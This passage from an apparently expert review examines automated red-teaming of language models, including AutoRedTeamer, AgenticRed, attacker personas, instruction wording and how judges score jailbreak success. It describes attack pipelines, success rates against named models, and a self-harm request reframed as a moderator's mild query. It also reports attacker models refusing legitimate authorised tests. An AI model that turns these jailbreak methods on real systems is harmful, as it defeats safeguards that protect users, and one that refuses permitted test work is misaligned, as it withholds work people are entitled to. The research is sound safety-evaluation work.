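To correct this, the tester can hold out some requests before the search, then run the few best pairs on them. With 200 held-out requests, the standard error at a 25% success rate is about 3 percentage points, so a pair with a true rate of 40% would stand out clearly from one that was only lucky and should fall back towards 25%. The tester should also run the single strategies on these requests, so that the baseline comes from the same test. A held-out test does not correct for a judge that makes the same mistakes on both sets, and it helps little if the new requests are rewordings of the old ones. The requests also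 stop being held out once the tester uses them to choose among many finalists.

A tester can also check whether combinations differ by more than chance before naming the best one. *Peer Pressure* (2026) does this for attackers and defenders in code security. It divides up the variation in their results as CART's experiment did for attackers and judges, then compares the leftover part with what chance would produce. With 120 attempts per pairing, the leftover variance was six times the chance level, so some attackers really were unusually effective against particular defenders. For the bias pairs, a ranking of the 11,781 measured rates would mean little unless they spread by clearly more than 6 points.

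### Who chooses the mixture

A person can choose the strategies in advance, as Maple and colleagues did with the eleven techniques in their benchmark. Choosing them takes expertise, and Help Net Security reports that new techniques are appearing faster than any operator can keep up with them.

Other systems let a model choose among several attack strategies. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a controller observes the target's behaviour and decides how to intervene next. Its tools include PAIR, five persuasion strategies and repeated sampling of a prompt, and its instructions contain a catalogue of tactics to encourage variety. The controller can respond to the conversation as it develops, but its first choice for a new target depends on what it learned in training.

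A pipeline that stores past results can use them to guide later tests, as CART does when it selects risk categories with Thompson sampling. When a test uses several strategies, however, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Zhang and colleagues divide the weight of such a test equally among its strategies in their analysis of CART. If a test with two strategies succeeds, each gets half the credit, even if one contributed nothing. The totals also don't show when two strategies work only together. Recording results for each combination avoids these problems but leaves fewer results per combination.

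Training can store the lessons in the attacker's weights instead. CognitiveAttack's finished attacker works this way, and *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Meta-Attacker" trained to find new jailbreaking strategies. But developers cannot look up why a trained attacker picked a mixture, the way they could with a table of past results. AgenticRed takes the most ambitious approach by having a model write the entire workflow, including the roles and their order.

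### AutoRedTeamer's two agents

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes a memory-based system with two agents. One agent builds a library of attacks and the other uses it.

The first agent, the strategy proposer, starts with four attacks from earlier work. It searches a database of research papers for recent methods and scores them for novelty, difference from the existing library and reported success. It then proposes new attacks, some of which combine ideas from several papers, writes the code and tests each attack on a subset of HarmBench. An attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time goes back for revision. The agent added eight attacks this way.

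The red-teaming agent can start from a specific request, or from a broad category of risk for which it writes the requests itself. For each request, it searches its memory for similar earlier cases and the success rates of the combinations it has tried, then picks an attack. A judge scores the reply, and a separate check replaces requests that have drifted from the original subject. The memory also records the sequence of attacks already applied to the current request, so the agent can add one that complements them.

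On 240 HarmBench requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B. The closest competitor was *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also discovers strategies automatically and succeeded 67% of the time. Against GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo did better, with 76% to AutoRedTeamer's 69%. Zhou and colleagues claim a 46% reduction in computation, which matches the drop from PAIR's 26 model calls per request to AutoRedTeamer's 14. However, AutoRedTeamer took almost four and a half hours to run, while PAIR took just over an hour and a half.

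To find out what the memory contributes, the team removed it, and in another version replaced the agent's choices with random ones. The table shows the results against GPT-4o, with PAIR for comparison:

| Version | Success rate | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69% | 16 |
| No memory | 43% | 24 |
| Random choice of attacks | 12% | 20 |
| PAIR alone | 53% | 27 |

Letting the model choose attacks by its own judgment added 31 points over random choice, and the memory added another 26. But without the memory, the agent did worse than always using PAIR, one of the attacks in its library. With the memory, it did 16 points better than always using PAIR, which is a more useful figure than the 57-point gain over random choice.

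The strategy proposer's contribution is less certain. Against Llama-3.1-70B, attacks succeeded 75% of the time with only the human-written strategies, 78% with only the proposer's and 82% with both. The accompanying text gives the last figure as 86%. With 240 requests, the 7-point gain from adding the proposer's strategies to the human-written ones has a standard error of nearly 4 points, if the two runs were independent.

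Zhou and colleagues also reran the ten best combinations from the memory, because a success rate recorded there might come from only some of the requests. The best pair succeeded 83% of the time, while its two strategies succeeded 63% and 40% of the time on their own. If the two worked independently, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. The team describes its best combinations as synergistic, and this pair clearly beats the better of its two strategies. However, its 5-point lead over the 78% figure is only about one and a half standard errors, and choosing the highest of ten results favors lucky ones. The reruns also used HarmBench, where the agent had found the pair, so they do not show how well it works on unfamiliar requests.

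That fixed pair did as well as the full system, which reached 82% by choosing attacks separately for each request. On this target, the memory may be useful mainly for finding one good mixture, which a tester could then apply to every request.

### AgenticRed writes the whole pipeline

In AgenticRed's search, GPT-5 designs the pipelines, starting from an archive of two supplied by the team. In each generation it writes three new ones, using ready-made functions that query the target and the judge, and fixes any code that crashes. Each new pipeline attempts 16 requests, and the most successful of the three then attempts 50 before it joins the archive with its score.

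Yuan and colleagues ran ten generations for each of three targets, at a cost of $500 to $1,000 per run. Sixteen requests is a small sample for choosing a winner. If three pipelines all had a true success rate of 50%, the best-scoring one would score about 10 points above that on average. Testing the winner on 50 requests removes most of this inflation from its recorded score, but it doesn't bring back a better pipeline that was eliminated by chance.

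The team rightly set some requests aside and tested the finished pipelines on them. But the headline rates of 96%, 98% and 100% may not come from those requests. The paper reports that the search reached 98% and 100% within a few generations, and all three rates are multiples of 2%, as scores on 50 requests would be. Success on the held-out requests also rose over the generations, so the pipelines do work on new requests. However, a score of 96% on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 86% to above 99%.

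The number of tries matters here too. Yuan and colleagues ran two of the finished pipelines on seven newer models. One succeeded on 85% of requests on average and needed 324 queries per success, while the other succeeded on 70% and needed 49. The first pipeline may have a better mixture of strategies, or it may succeed more often only because it makes more queries. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the pipelines with equal numbers of queries.

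### A success rate of 96% and a score of 0.58

AgenticRed's search used HarmBench's yes-or-no classifier as its judge. Yuan and colleagues also scored the results with StrongREJECT, which gives refusals a 0 and grades other replies up to 1 for how specific and convincing they are.

| Target | HarmBench success rate | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 0.59 |
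| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0.85 |

In the first row, 96% is a share of requests and 0.58 is an average grade, so the difference between them does not mean that 38% of the attacks were false successes. If each successful reply scored about 0.6 and each failure scored 0, the average would be 0.58 with no false successes. At the other extreme, if 58% of the replies scored 1 and the rest scored 0, about 40% of the successes on HarmBench would have scored 0 on StrongREJECT. Publishing the distribution of scores would show which case is closer to the truth.

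Five people examined 200 of the project's replies, including 151 that the HarmBench classifier had counted as successes. The majority agreed with 138 of those, which leaves 13 false successes, or about 9%. People answered yes or no, so a reply that complied but was vague or incomplete could still pass. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from such replies, rather than from refusals that the classifier mistook for successes.

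The higher score for Qwen3-8B also does not show that its safeguards are weaker. Its success rate is only 4 points above Llama-2-7B's, and it is a newer model that may write more specific answers to any question. The attacker was also different. Scoring each model's answers to harmless questions in a similar way would have shown how much of the difference comes from general ability.

Scores from the second judge, StrongREJECT, support AgenticRed's lead over earlier methods. Against Llama-3-8B, PAIR has a reported success rate of 75% and a StrongREJECT score of 0.12, compared with 98% and 0.59 for AgenticRed. The lead should have narrowed under the second judge if the search had mainly learned to exploit the HarmBench classifier's mistakes.

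### Removing one part at a time

Yuan and colleagues varied AgenticRed's search one part at a time. When GPT-5 wrote one candidate per generation instead of three, the best score fell by 6 points, or only three requests in 50. When they removed the stronger of the two starting pipelines, the search stopped improving after the second generation. With DeepSeek-R1 as the designer, the search barely improved on its starting archive. With a weaker attacker model, the success rate fell but was still higher than that of earlier methods. The designer and its starting material thus seem to matter more than competition among candidates, though only repeated searches could rule out luck.

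Starting material also limits what the designer invents, so a model that can write any workflow may still keep reusing the same techniques. Against Llama-2-7B, two familiar techniques appeared in all ten generations and a third in eight. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the published red-teaming research in the designer's training data.

These experiments changed the search but did not alter the finished pipelines. One pipeline includes an attacker, a role that comments on earlier prompts, and a role that revises the attacker's guidance. The team would have to remove each role in turn and rerun the pipeline with the same number of queries to learn which roles are necessary.

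Even that test can mislead when parts overlap. In the refund example, dropping the weaker strategy from the merged message lowers the success rate by only 8 points, although the strategy has a 20% success rate on its own. If two strategies did exactly the same job, dropping either one would not change the success rate, so both would look useless.

*MAStrike* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be combined. The weaker refund strategy adds 20 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 14. The stronger one adds 30 if first and 18 if second, so its value is 24, and the two values sum to the combined 38%. *MAStrike* applies the method to agents that an attacker might take over in a team, not to prompt strategies. It finds that two agents with high individual values do not necessarily make a strong pair,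 so a tester who combines the two best single strategies may miss a better mixture.

The drawback is the number of tests. AutoRedTeamer's twelve attacks have 4,095 possible combinations even if their order makes no difference, and trying each on 50 requests would take about 205,000 attempts. A tester can instead estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but this increases sampling error.

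## How the wording of instructions controls each role's output

A tester can keep every role and strategy in place and still change a pipeline's results by rewording the instructions. Instructions can control the subject a model writes about, the form of its answer, the style of the attack, and whether the model does the job at all. For the attacker in the shop test, that might look like this:

| What it controls | Instruction to the attacker | How control can fail |
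|---|---|---|
| Subject | Try to obtain a refund date | It asks when a parcel will arrive |
| Form | Return one customer message and nothing else | It returns three messages with comments |
| Style | Write as a customer in a hurry | The message shows no hurry |
| Doing the job | The shop is testing its own assistant | It declines to write the message |

Some of these failures are easy to miss. For example, a question about a parcel passes through the pipeline like any other message, and the results include it as an attack that the assistant resisted.

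### Replies that a program cannot read

Pipelines usually require structured output, which is text in a fixed format such as a list or the labelled fields that PAIR's attacker returns. If a model omits a field or adds an introductory sentence, the program that reads the reply may be unable to parse it. The program can then request another reply, drop the round or record a default value.

Dropping rounds with unreadable verdicts can distort the result. Suppose the shop assistant promises a refund date in 20 of 100 replies, and the judge marks each of these as a failure and quotes the offending sentence. Stray quotation marks make 8 of those 20 verdicts unreadable, while only 4 of the 80 passes are unreadable. Dropping these 12 rounds lowers the measured failure rate from 20% to about 14% (12 of 88).

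| Treatment of the 12 unreadable verdicts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 12/88 = 13.6% |
| Count them as passes | 12/100 = 12% |
| Count them as failures | 24/100 = 24% |

The true rate is 20%. Dropping unreadable verdicts biases the measured rate unless passes and failures are equally likely to be unreadable. On its own, 13.6% looks like the result for all rounds, but if the tester also reports how many rounds were lost, a reader can work out that the true rate is between 12% and 24%.

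Asking again after an unreadable answer works well for a judge, because the reply being judged stays the same, but asking an attacker again produces a different attack. Feffer and colleagues had their attacker write prompts in lists of twenty. Their published code discarded any list it could not read and raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, before trying again. The paper describes the temperature as fixed, but when an instruction often led to unreadable lists, the attacker wrote more of its first drafts at a higher temperature.

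### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

That program was part of the most thorough study so far of how instructions affect automated red teaming. Feffer and colleagues first compared the instructions from the 228 exercises they had collected and sorted the differences into thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the subject, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the required expertise, the system under attack and how it is accessed, the rules of conduct, the assigned role, the evaluation method, the required format, the limits on time or queries, whether participants work at the same time, and the incentives.

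Attacker instructions vary widely in length. One specially trained attacker received a single line, while PAIR's instructions exceed 500 words. Instructions for people usually set limits, such as a ban on destructive actions, but those for models often tell the attacker to disregard limits, which may be necessary to get past the model's safety training. People tend to have their findings evaluated afterwards, whereas an automated attacker often receives a score that shapes its next attempt.

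### An experiment with 45 instruction sets

The team then varied the instructions while keeping the attacker and the attack method the same:

1. **Templates.** They took five sets of instructions written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.
2. **Subjects.** GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, rewrote each template for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of specificity. This gave 45 instruction sets.
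3. **Attacks.** The same model wrote 100 prompts from each set. These did not work when sent as they were, so PAIR refined them.
4. **Targets and judge.** Five open models, three from the Mistral family and two from the GLM family, received the attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The table shows the share of those attacks that succeeded.

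| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The overall dip at intermediate specificity appeared only for psychological harm, where success rates were 20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7% as the instructions became narrower. For autonomy, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3%, with almost all of the fall at the last step. For physical harm, it fell slightly at each step, from 14.6% to 12.5%.

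Making the instructions narrower also changed their subject. For autonomy, the broad instruction concerned people's ability to make their own decisions, the intermediate one concerned copyright, and the narrow one added the example of copying a long passage from a particular novel. A model may have stronger or weaker safeguards against copying novels than against undermining a person's independence, however specific the instruction is. There was only one such series for each kind of harm, so the results for specificity are based on nine descriptions of risk.

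PAIR's own instructions, which stayed the same throughout, also complicate the results. The 45 instruction sets shaped the first drafts, but much of the attacks' success came from PAIR's revisions. The experiment is therefore probably better evidence of how instructions affect what an attacker asks for than of how they affect its style. One of the published attacks, written from instructions about self-harm, casts the target as a forum moderator looking for distressed members in order to help them. A target is more likely to answer such a mild request, but the judge will also rate the answer as less harmful, so mild requests could raise or lower the success rate.

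### Where the missing results were

Feffer and colleagues attribute the 1,688 missing results to irregular failures in the models' responses. Counting them all as unsuccessful attacks would lower the overall success rate from about 17% to 16%, and counting them all as successful would raise it to 23%.

The paper's confidence intervals give a good indication of which instruction sets lost the most results, which the paper doesn't report. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of a rate and widens as the number of results falls. Each combination of harm and specificity should have 2,500 results, and most of the published intervals fit a number close to that. For narrow instructions about physical harm, the rate is 12.5% and the interval extends 1.6 points either way, which implies only about 1,650 results. Roughly a third of that group's results are missing, and they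 account for about half of all the losses. These instructions concerned making a poison, so a model or a filter may have blocked some of the output.

The average for narrow instructions is inflated because so many results are missing for physical harm, which had the lowest success rate of the three harms. Giving the three harms equal weight lowers that average from 17.3% to 16.8% and hardly changes the average for intermediate instructions. The missing results therefore account for a third of the apparent recovery at the narrow level.

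### What the mixed model adds

A simple comparison of averages can mislead if, say, one kind of harm is easier to draw out than another. Feffer and colleagues therefore used a mixed model, a regression in which each target, each kind of harm and each template has its own baseline. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{specificity}}+\beta_{\text{length}}+\beta_{\text{examples}}+\beta_{\text{definitions}}+u_{\text{target}}+u_{\text{harm}}+u_{\text{template}}$$

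The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each *β* after the first is the effect of one property of the instructions, and each *u* moves the baseline up or down for a particular target, harm or template. The team tested a property by removing its term from the equation and measuring how much worse the model fitted the results.

All four properties passed this test at the 5% threshold, though definitions of harm did so only narrowly (*p* = 0.042). Length had by far the strongest statistical support. After adjustment for the baselines, short instructions did better than long ones, reversing their order in the simple averages. Medium-length instructions did worst with or without the adjustment.

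The four properties together explain 6.2% of the variation in success, and adding the baselines raises this to 10.1%. Most of the variation therefore comes from factors outside the statistical model, so knowing the instructions would not help much in predicting the result of a single attack. The effects are still important, because a rise from 14.4% to 21.7% means about 50% more successes.

Feffer and colleagues also conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target, which is true only when the targets are about equally easy to attack, as these five were. Among the five, a typical difference between targets multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, enough to raise a 17% success rate to 21%, and a typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied them by 1.24. When the team added an unnamed proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the factor for targets rose from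 1.31 to 5.7 because the new model resisted far more attacks.

### Five templates and two effects

The team assigned specificity experimentally, but examples and definitions came with the original templates:

| Template | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Yes | Yes |

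The comparison of 21.7% with 14.4% is thus between two templates and three others. Even if the two with examples had the highest success rates, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose two templates from five. The 20,812 results make each template's rate more precise but don't add templates. The comparison by length has a similar problem, since much of the difference between short and long instructions is the difference between KAIST's template and the UK institute's.

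The published averages also imply that Anthropic's template succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than Meta's, if each template contributed about the same number of results. Anthropic's and the UK institute's templates averaged 21.7%, so their rates add up to 43.4 points. Meta's and the UK institute's averaged 15.1%, so theirs add up to 30.2. The UK institute's rate is in both sums, so the difference between the sums is the gap between Anthropic's and Meta's rates.

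Anthropic's template has examples but no definitions, and Meta's has definitions but no examples, so the gap between their success rates contributes to both reported effects. If both templates had succeeded at the average of their two rates, the advantage of examples would be about 2 points instead of 7, and definitions would appear to help by about 2 points instead of hurting by nearly 4.

The two templates differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Anthropic's template encourages testers to be creative and ask open questions, while Meta's tells them to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep each message to 30 words. An attacker that followed Meta's rules might well do worse, whether or not the instructions defined harm.

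A second experiment strengthens this doubt. When the frontier model replaced GLM-4.7-Flash as the writer of instructions and attacks, differences between templates became much larger. Specificity and length still had clear effects, but examples (*p* = 0.083) and definitions (*p* = 0.182) no longer did. The team then removed the template baselines from the statistical model, and all four effects became highly significant. But removing them means treating thousands of attacks from five templates as independent evidence. The analysis with baselines is more reliable, and it leaves the effects of examples and definitions unproven.

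Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other features of the templates may be responsible. A direct test would compare four versions of each template: with examples, with definitions, with both and with neither. For the shop, the four versions of the attacker's instructions could differ only in whether they include a sample customer message and a definition of what counts as a promised date.

### Personas and expert labels

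Designers often try to control an attacker's style by giving it a persona. Deng and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding personas to RainbowPlus, a system that rewrites harmful requests using a list of risk categories and attack styles. They wrote two expert personas and two of ordinary users. A model also generated a new persona for each request, and this persona replaced the current one if it scored at least as high for suitability. The 2025 study targeted only GPT-4o, and Deng and colleagues extended the test to six targets in 2026. The table gives success rates per attempt.

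| Persona | One target (2025) | Average of six targets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% |
| Better expert | 28% | 25.7% |
| Other expert | 18% | about 21% |
| Two ordinary users | 13% and 13% | 14.3% and 13.3% |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% |

The 2025 paper reports an improvement of up to 144%, while the best improvement with six targets was 68%. The experts still had an advantage in the second study, but the two fixed personas of ordinary users, which had slightly beaten the baseline in the first, fell slightly below it.

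The expert personas' descriptions included a motive and matching skills, while those of ordinary users focused on details such as age, religion and wealth. Deng and colleagues suggest that motives raise the success rate and personal details add variety. That is plausible, but a motive could work just as well without an invented person. In the shop test, for example, the instruction "ask for a date because of a household budget" includes a motive but no biography.

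The better expert persona may also have succeeded simply because it pushed the attacker towards the same style every time, whereas RainbowPlus spread its attempts over many. The 2025 paper links the persona's success to a framing that was already on RainbowPlus's list of styles. Using that style throughout, with no persona, would show how much the persona added. Personas were also a poor substitute for RainbowPlus's styles and categories. When the team removed these and kept only the invented personas, success fell from 23% to 16% for experts and from 15% to 8% for ordinary users.

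Many role instructions only call the model an expert. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes, as a minimum standard, that a model labelled an expert in a task should do at least as well as the same model without the label. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that labels can fall short of this standard. Expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, although they improved some kinds of writing and made models safer. A long description of a safety monitor improved results on JailbreakBench by 17.7%, compared with 8.9% for a minimal description. Models trained more heavily to follow such instructions gained more safety and lost more accuracy.

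These tests did not involve red-team roles, but they are a reason for caution about labelling a judge as an expert. The label may make the judge stricter without making it better at recognising false statements. A designer can run the judge with and without the label on replies that people have already marked, and keep the label only if it reduces errors.

### Attackers that refuse the job

Safety training, which may have made GPT-3.5 a weaker attacker in PAIR, can also make an attacker refuse. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacker's step-by-step reasoning because it led to refusals. Deng and colleagues saw reluctance in people too when they had 11 practitioners write personas for an attacker. Those who wrote in the first person were less willing to escalate, and one said that writing "I" felt too close.

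The security firm Dreadnode met the problem in the agent that sets up its tests. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes how this agent takes a goal in plain language, selects from more than 45 attack methods and 450 prompt transformations, and writes and runs the test code. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests because the underlying model classifies the operator's goal as harmful. The firm therefore used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge in its main test. The model was Kimi 2.5 according to the article and Kimi K2 Instruct according to the paper.

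Refusals can make a target look safe when nobody has tested it. Suppose the shop asks an attacker for 100 messages that might draw out a refund date and 100 that might provoke the assistant into insulting a customer. The attacker writes nearly all of the first group but refuses most of the second:

| | Promised date | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Messages requested | 100 | 100 |
| Messages written | 95 | 20 |
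| Assistant's failures | 19 | 8 |
| Rate if refusals count as resisted attacks | 19% | 8% |
| Rate if the tester drops refusals | 20% | 40% |

Insults look like the smaller problem under the first way of counting and the larger one under the second. Neither count is reliable, because the 20 messages the attacker wrote may differ from the 80 it refused to write. The tester should report refusals separately for each subject and find another way to write the missing messages.

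Choosing a more willing model, as Dreadnode did, reduces the gaps but also changes the attacker and sometimes the judge. In Dreadnode's main test, the system ran 674 attacks covering 68 goals against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, but by their own labels, 401 attacks (59.5%) fully succeeded, 20 partially succeeded and 253 were refused by the target.

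The higher figure apparently counts findings, the system's term for results worth reviewing. There were 573, or 85% of 674. Full and partial successes account for only 421, so the other 152 were evidently attacks the system had labelled as refusals. Exactly 152 findings also have the lowest severity rating. The 59.5% figure, or 62.5% with partial successes included, is better for comparing Llama Scout with another model.

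### Attackers that drift, and what fifteen conversations can show

An attacker model can also comply at first and gradually stop attacking. Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues state in *ADVERSA* (2026) that ordinary models refuse about 85% of requests to write attacks, though they cite no source. To avoid refusals, they trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as an attacker. In early trials of 30 rounds, it began to copy the target's friendly tone, and by rounds 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights instead of attacking.

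The team thinks the attacker drifted because its training examples contained only single messages. As a conversation grew longer, the target's polite replies filled more of the attacker's input and drew its writing towards the same style. The team cut conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker to pursue its objective in every message. These changes reduced the drift but did not end it, and the team concludes that the attacker needs training on whole conversations.

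The main experiment had one conversation for each combination of five objectives and three targets, and four of the 15 conversations (26.7%) succeeded. If the conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 8% to 55%. The real uncertainty is probably greater because the same five objectives were used for every target.

Comparisons between targets are weaker still:

| Target | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
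|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1% to 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1% to 72% |

Claude's rate is twice that of the others because of a single conversation. If the true rates were 40% and 20%, a tester would need about 80 conversations per target for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues likewise describe the percentages as observations from a pilot, not as properties of the models.

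The attacker also refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini, and each refusal used up one of the ten rounds. The team warns that this makes Gemini look more resistant than it was. The effect may be small, since all four successes came in the first two rounds and Gemini's conversations had 41 rounds in total, but it would matter if one of the refusals came at the start.

Drift also makes one of the study's findings harder to interpret. In conversations where the attack never succeeded, the targets gave away less in later rounds. The team interprets this as the models detecting persistent pressure and resisting it more firmly. An attacker that was losing track of its objective would produce the same pattern, because a harmless message gives the target nothing harmful to answer. Scoring whether each attacker message still pursued the objective would help separate the two explanations,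 and the team could do this with the conversations it already has.

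## When an attack counts as a success

A success rate depends on what a reply must do to count as a success. Suppose a customer presses the shop assistant for a refund date, and it answers, "Your refund will arrive on 30 February, by flying pig." The assistant hasn't refused, and it has named a date of sorts, but nobody would rely on it, so one judge would record a broken rule and another a harmless joke.

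### Refusing, complying and causing harm

A tester can ask whether the assistant avoided refusing, whether it did what the customer asked, and whether its reply could cause harm:

| Assistant's reply | Did not refuse | Did what was asked | Could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't promise a date. | No | No | No |
| Of course! Refunds are a pleasure to arrange. | Yes | No | No |
| It will arrive on 30 February, by flying pig. | Yes | Arguably | No |
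| It will arrive on Friday. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues give a similar example in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). A model asked for fake news writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it isn't true. A judge that looks only for refusals counts this as a success, while a person may decide that the headline could not plausibly hurt anyone.

The standard can reasonably vary with the request. When Wan and colleagues labelled replies themselves, they counted steps towards a weapon as a success even if they might not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. The second standard is harder to apply. A labeller who can program can tell whether code would run, but may not know whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

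The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published benchmark. By their reading of the provider's policy, one was clearly forbidden, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, even if the judge is accurate.

Few researchers state which standard they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model. The review covers papers from major conferences up to June 2025, so practice elsewhere may differ.

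### From lists of phrases to graded scores

The simplest judge searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it tests only for refusal. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 entries, including "never" and "is not", so it can also misclassify a fully compliant answer as a refusal.

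Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that phrase matching can greatly overstate an attack's success. They tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Phrase matching gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, while a model that graded the usefulness of the replies gave it 2.7%, the lowest. In 31 of 50 replies that they checked by hand, the target had only translated the request back into English.

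A safety classifier is a model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. Its output depends on which text it is given and which harms it covers. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI's Moderation service only the reply, and the service had no category for misinformation. It missed many fake news stories and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. HarmBench's classifier is also given the request, and it checks whether the reply is a clear instance of the requested behaviour.

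A model judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for grading. These range from a one-line request for a harm rating to a page of rules, so two judges built on the same model can apply different standards.

StrongREJECT, the grading method that gave AgenticRed's pipelines lower marks than HarmBench did, began as a response to inflated success rates. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how much a reply would help someone with a harmful aim. A model decides whether the reply is a refusal (*q* = 1) or not (*q* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is from 1 to 5. The score is

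$$(1-q)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Under the instructions, a reply with no relevant content counts as a refusal, so "Refunds are a pleasure to arrange" scores 0. The flying pig is harder to score because it names an exact day, which might earn 5 for specificity, but deserves 1 for being convincing. Its score is then 0.5, the same as for a reply with middling ratings on both. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5, so the joke just fails. But the judge must choose the higher rating when unsure, and a 2 for convincingness would make the joke a success. Multiplying the two rescaled ratings instead of averaging them would give a completely unconvincing reply 0.

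Souly and colleagues compared several judges with people's ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Judge | Average excess over the human rating | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 |

Phrase matching even tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. One reason, the team found, is that getting past a refusal often makes the target less capable. The team ran 37 attacks on a model that would answer anything because its safety training had been removed. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to produce worse answers from this one. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore overrates the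 attacks that damage the answer most.

### Eight evaluators on the same replies

In CART's experiment with seven attackers and seven judges, each judge influenced which tests came next, so no two judges scored the same replies. Wan and colleagues avoided this by collecting the replies first. They ran Zou and colleagues' suffix search on two older Llama models, with 520 requests each, and gave all 1,040 replies to eight evaluators from the papers they had reviewed.

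By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. For both models together, the human labels contain 48 successes, and each evaluator's errors follow from the published counts:

| Evaluator | Successes counted | False successes | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 68 | 27 (40%) | 7 |
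| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 6 (18%) | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 45 (78%) | 35 |
| Model judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 48 | 16 (33%) | 16 |
| Model judge, yes or no, no criteria | 50 | 12 (24%) | 10 |
| Model judge, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 65 | 24 (37%) | 7 |
| Model judge, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 8 (17%) | 9 |

The judge with the 1–5 scale counted 48 successes, the same number as the human labeller. But a third of the judge's successes were false positives, and it missed an equal number of real ones. A judge's success rate can match the human rate because its errors cancel out, and they may not cancel out on the next model.

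The same judge's success rate also depended heavily on the cutoff. It was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, but the same ratings gave 1.3% when only the maximum score counted, the rule Yang and colleagues used for CognitiveAttack. The 0–10 judge's rate barely changed when the team changed its cutoff, because nearly all its scores were near 0 or 10.

Two evaluators ranked the models' safety in opposite order. Under OpenAI Moderation, the attack success rate was 3.5% for the older model and 7.7% for the newer one, while under the HarmBench classifier it was 4.4% and 1.9%. Only the Moderation difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human labels show no reliable difference between the models. Moderation had flagged refusals by the newer model, and the HarmBench classifier had missed much of the newer model's fake news.

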